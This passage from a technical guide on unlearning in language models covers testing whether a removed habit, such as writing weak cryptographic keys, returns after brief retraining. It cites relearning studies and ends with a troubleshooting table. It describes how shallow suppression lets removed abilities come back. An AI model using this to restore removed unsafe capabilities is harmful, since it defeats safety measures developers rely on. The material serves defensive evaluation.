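The last test is to train each version briefly on related data and measure how soon the behaviour returns. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why testing outputs cannot replace this test. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were nearly identical in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the difference came from what the bilingual model's weights still contained.

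Luo and colleagues offer an explanation. In their artificial grammar, the models stopped writing the deleted rules early but could still interpret them in a prompt for a long time afterwards. The number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1 divided by the learning rate. The number needed for the internal representation to fade was proportional to 1 divided by the learning rate squared, as they would expect if random noise accumulating in the updates caused the fading. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps and fading takes a hundred times as many, so fine-tuning at a low learning rate is likely to stop long before the representation fades.

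A similar pattern appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then trained on English alone. The model soon stopped writing French, but it recovered French immediately if French text was reintroduced before the representation had faded. In two small Qwen coding models trained toward one formatting style, the pattern appeared only in some cases.

Penalties have had this problem too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models quickly recovered forgotten facts after gradient ascent or NPO, while models retrained without those facts resisted recovery best. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), most of the accuracy that gradient ascent had removed came back after very brief training, and a more selective method only slowed its return.

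The retraining data determine what the test can show, because the model may relearn the forgotten answers if the data contain them. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) therefore uses paragraphs on the same subject that leave out the answers to the test questions, so any recovery must come from information that was still in the model.

Further training on related subject matter may not be enough to bring back what a model has unlearned. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), suppression of a memorised secret survived training on background text from the same domain, but failed almost at once when training included the secret. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that similar wording mattered more than a shared subject. After models had unlearned the names of some fictitious authors, training on harmless questions in the same form about other authors restored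 those names more readily than training on different questions about the same authors.

For weak keys, this suggests that the greatest risk may come from later training on harmless code that looks like the penalised examples. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the material in many ways before suppressing it, and a developer could vary the coding requests in the same way. Yoon and colleagues also recommend using the same number of steps for every dataset, testing after each step and reporting the highest recovery. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so the developer should calculate this figure the same way for every version of the model.

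How much recovery is acceptable depends on the aim. A model that can recognise weak keys in a code review will probably relearn to write them quickly if someone trains it on weak keys, and that is no reason to reject the model. The removal would have failed if ordinary training on harmless code brought weak keys back faster than they appear in the clean version given the same training.

If a model must not have the ability at all, changes late in training are a poor choice. Lee, Foote and colleagues made an unlearned model more resistant to relearning by adding noise to its weights and then training it to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise. At its strongest setting, this method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute. *DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing medical text during pretraining made the subject harder to relearn than either filtering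 the data or unlearning it afterwards.

### Symptoms and likely causes

The causes in this table are first guesses, and each needs a further test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Weak keys return with the training prompt or a similar one | The model tied the habit to that prompt | Vary the prompt's wording and compare with the irrelevant version |
| Answers include "DO NOT USE" | The warning counted toward the loss | Mask the warning |
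| Weak keys become rarer, but secure keys don't become more common | Training did not specify a replacement | Add secure answers to the same requests |
| Preferred and rejected answers both lose probability | Likelihood displacement | Check which answers gained, then change the pairs |
| Answers become repetitive or garbled | The penalty is too strong or ran too long | Go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the penalty |
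| The clean version does equally well | The secure answers did the work | Leave out the insecure answers |
| The irrelevant version does equally well | Any fixed prompt or similar disturbance has this effect | Don't credit the treatment's content |
| The model misses weak keys in code review | Training removed knowledge along with the habit | Penalise fewer tokens and train on code reviews |
| The house style disappears too | The treatment blocked learning in general | Reduce its strength or make it more specific |
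| Weak keys return after training on harmless code | The suppression was shallow | Include secure answers in later training and test again afterwards |
| Results differ greatly between seeds | The method is unstable | Run more seeds and test the final model separately |
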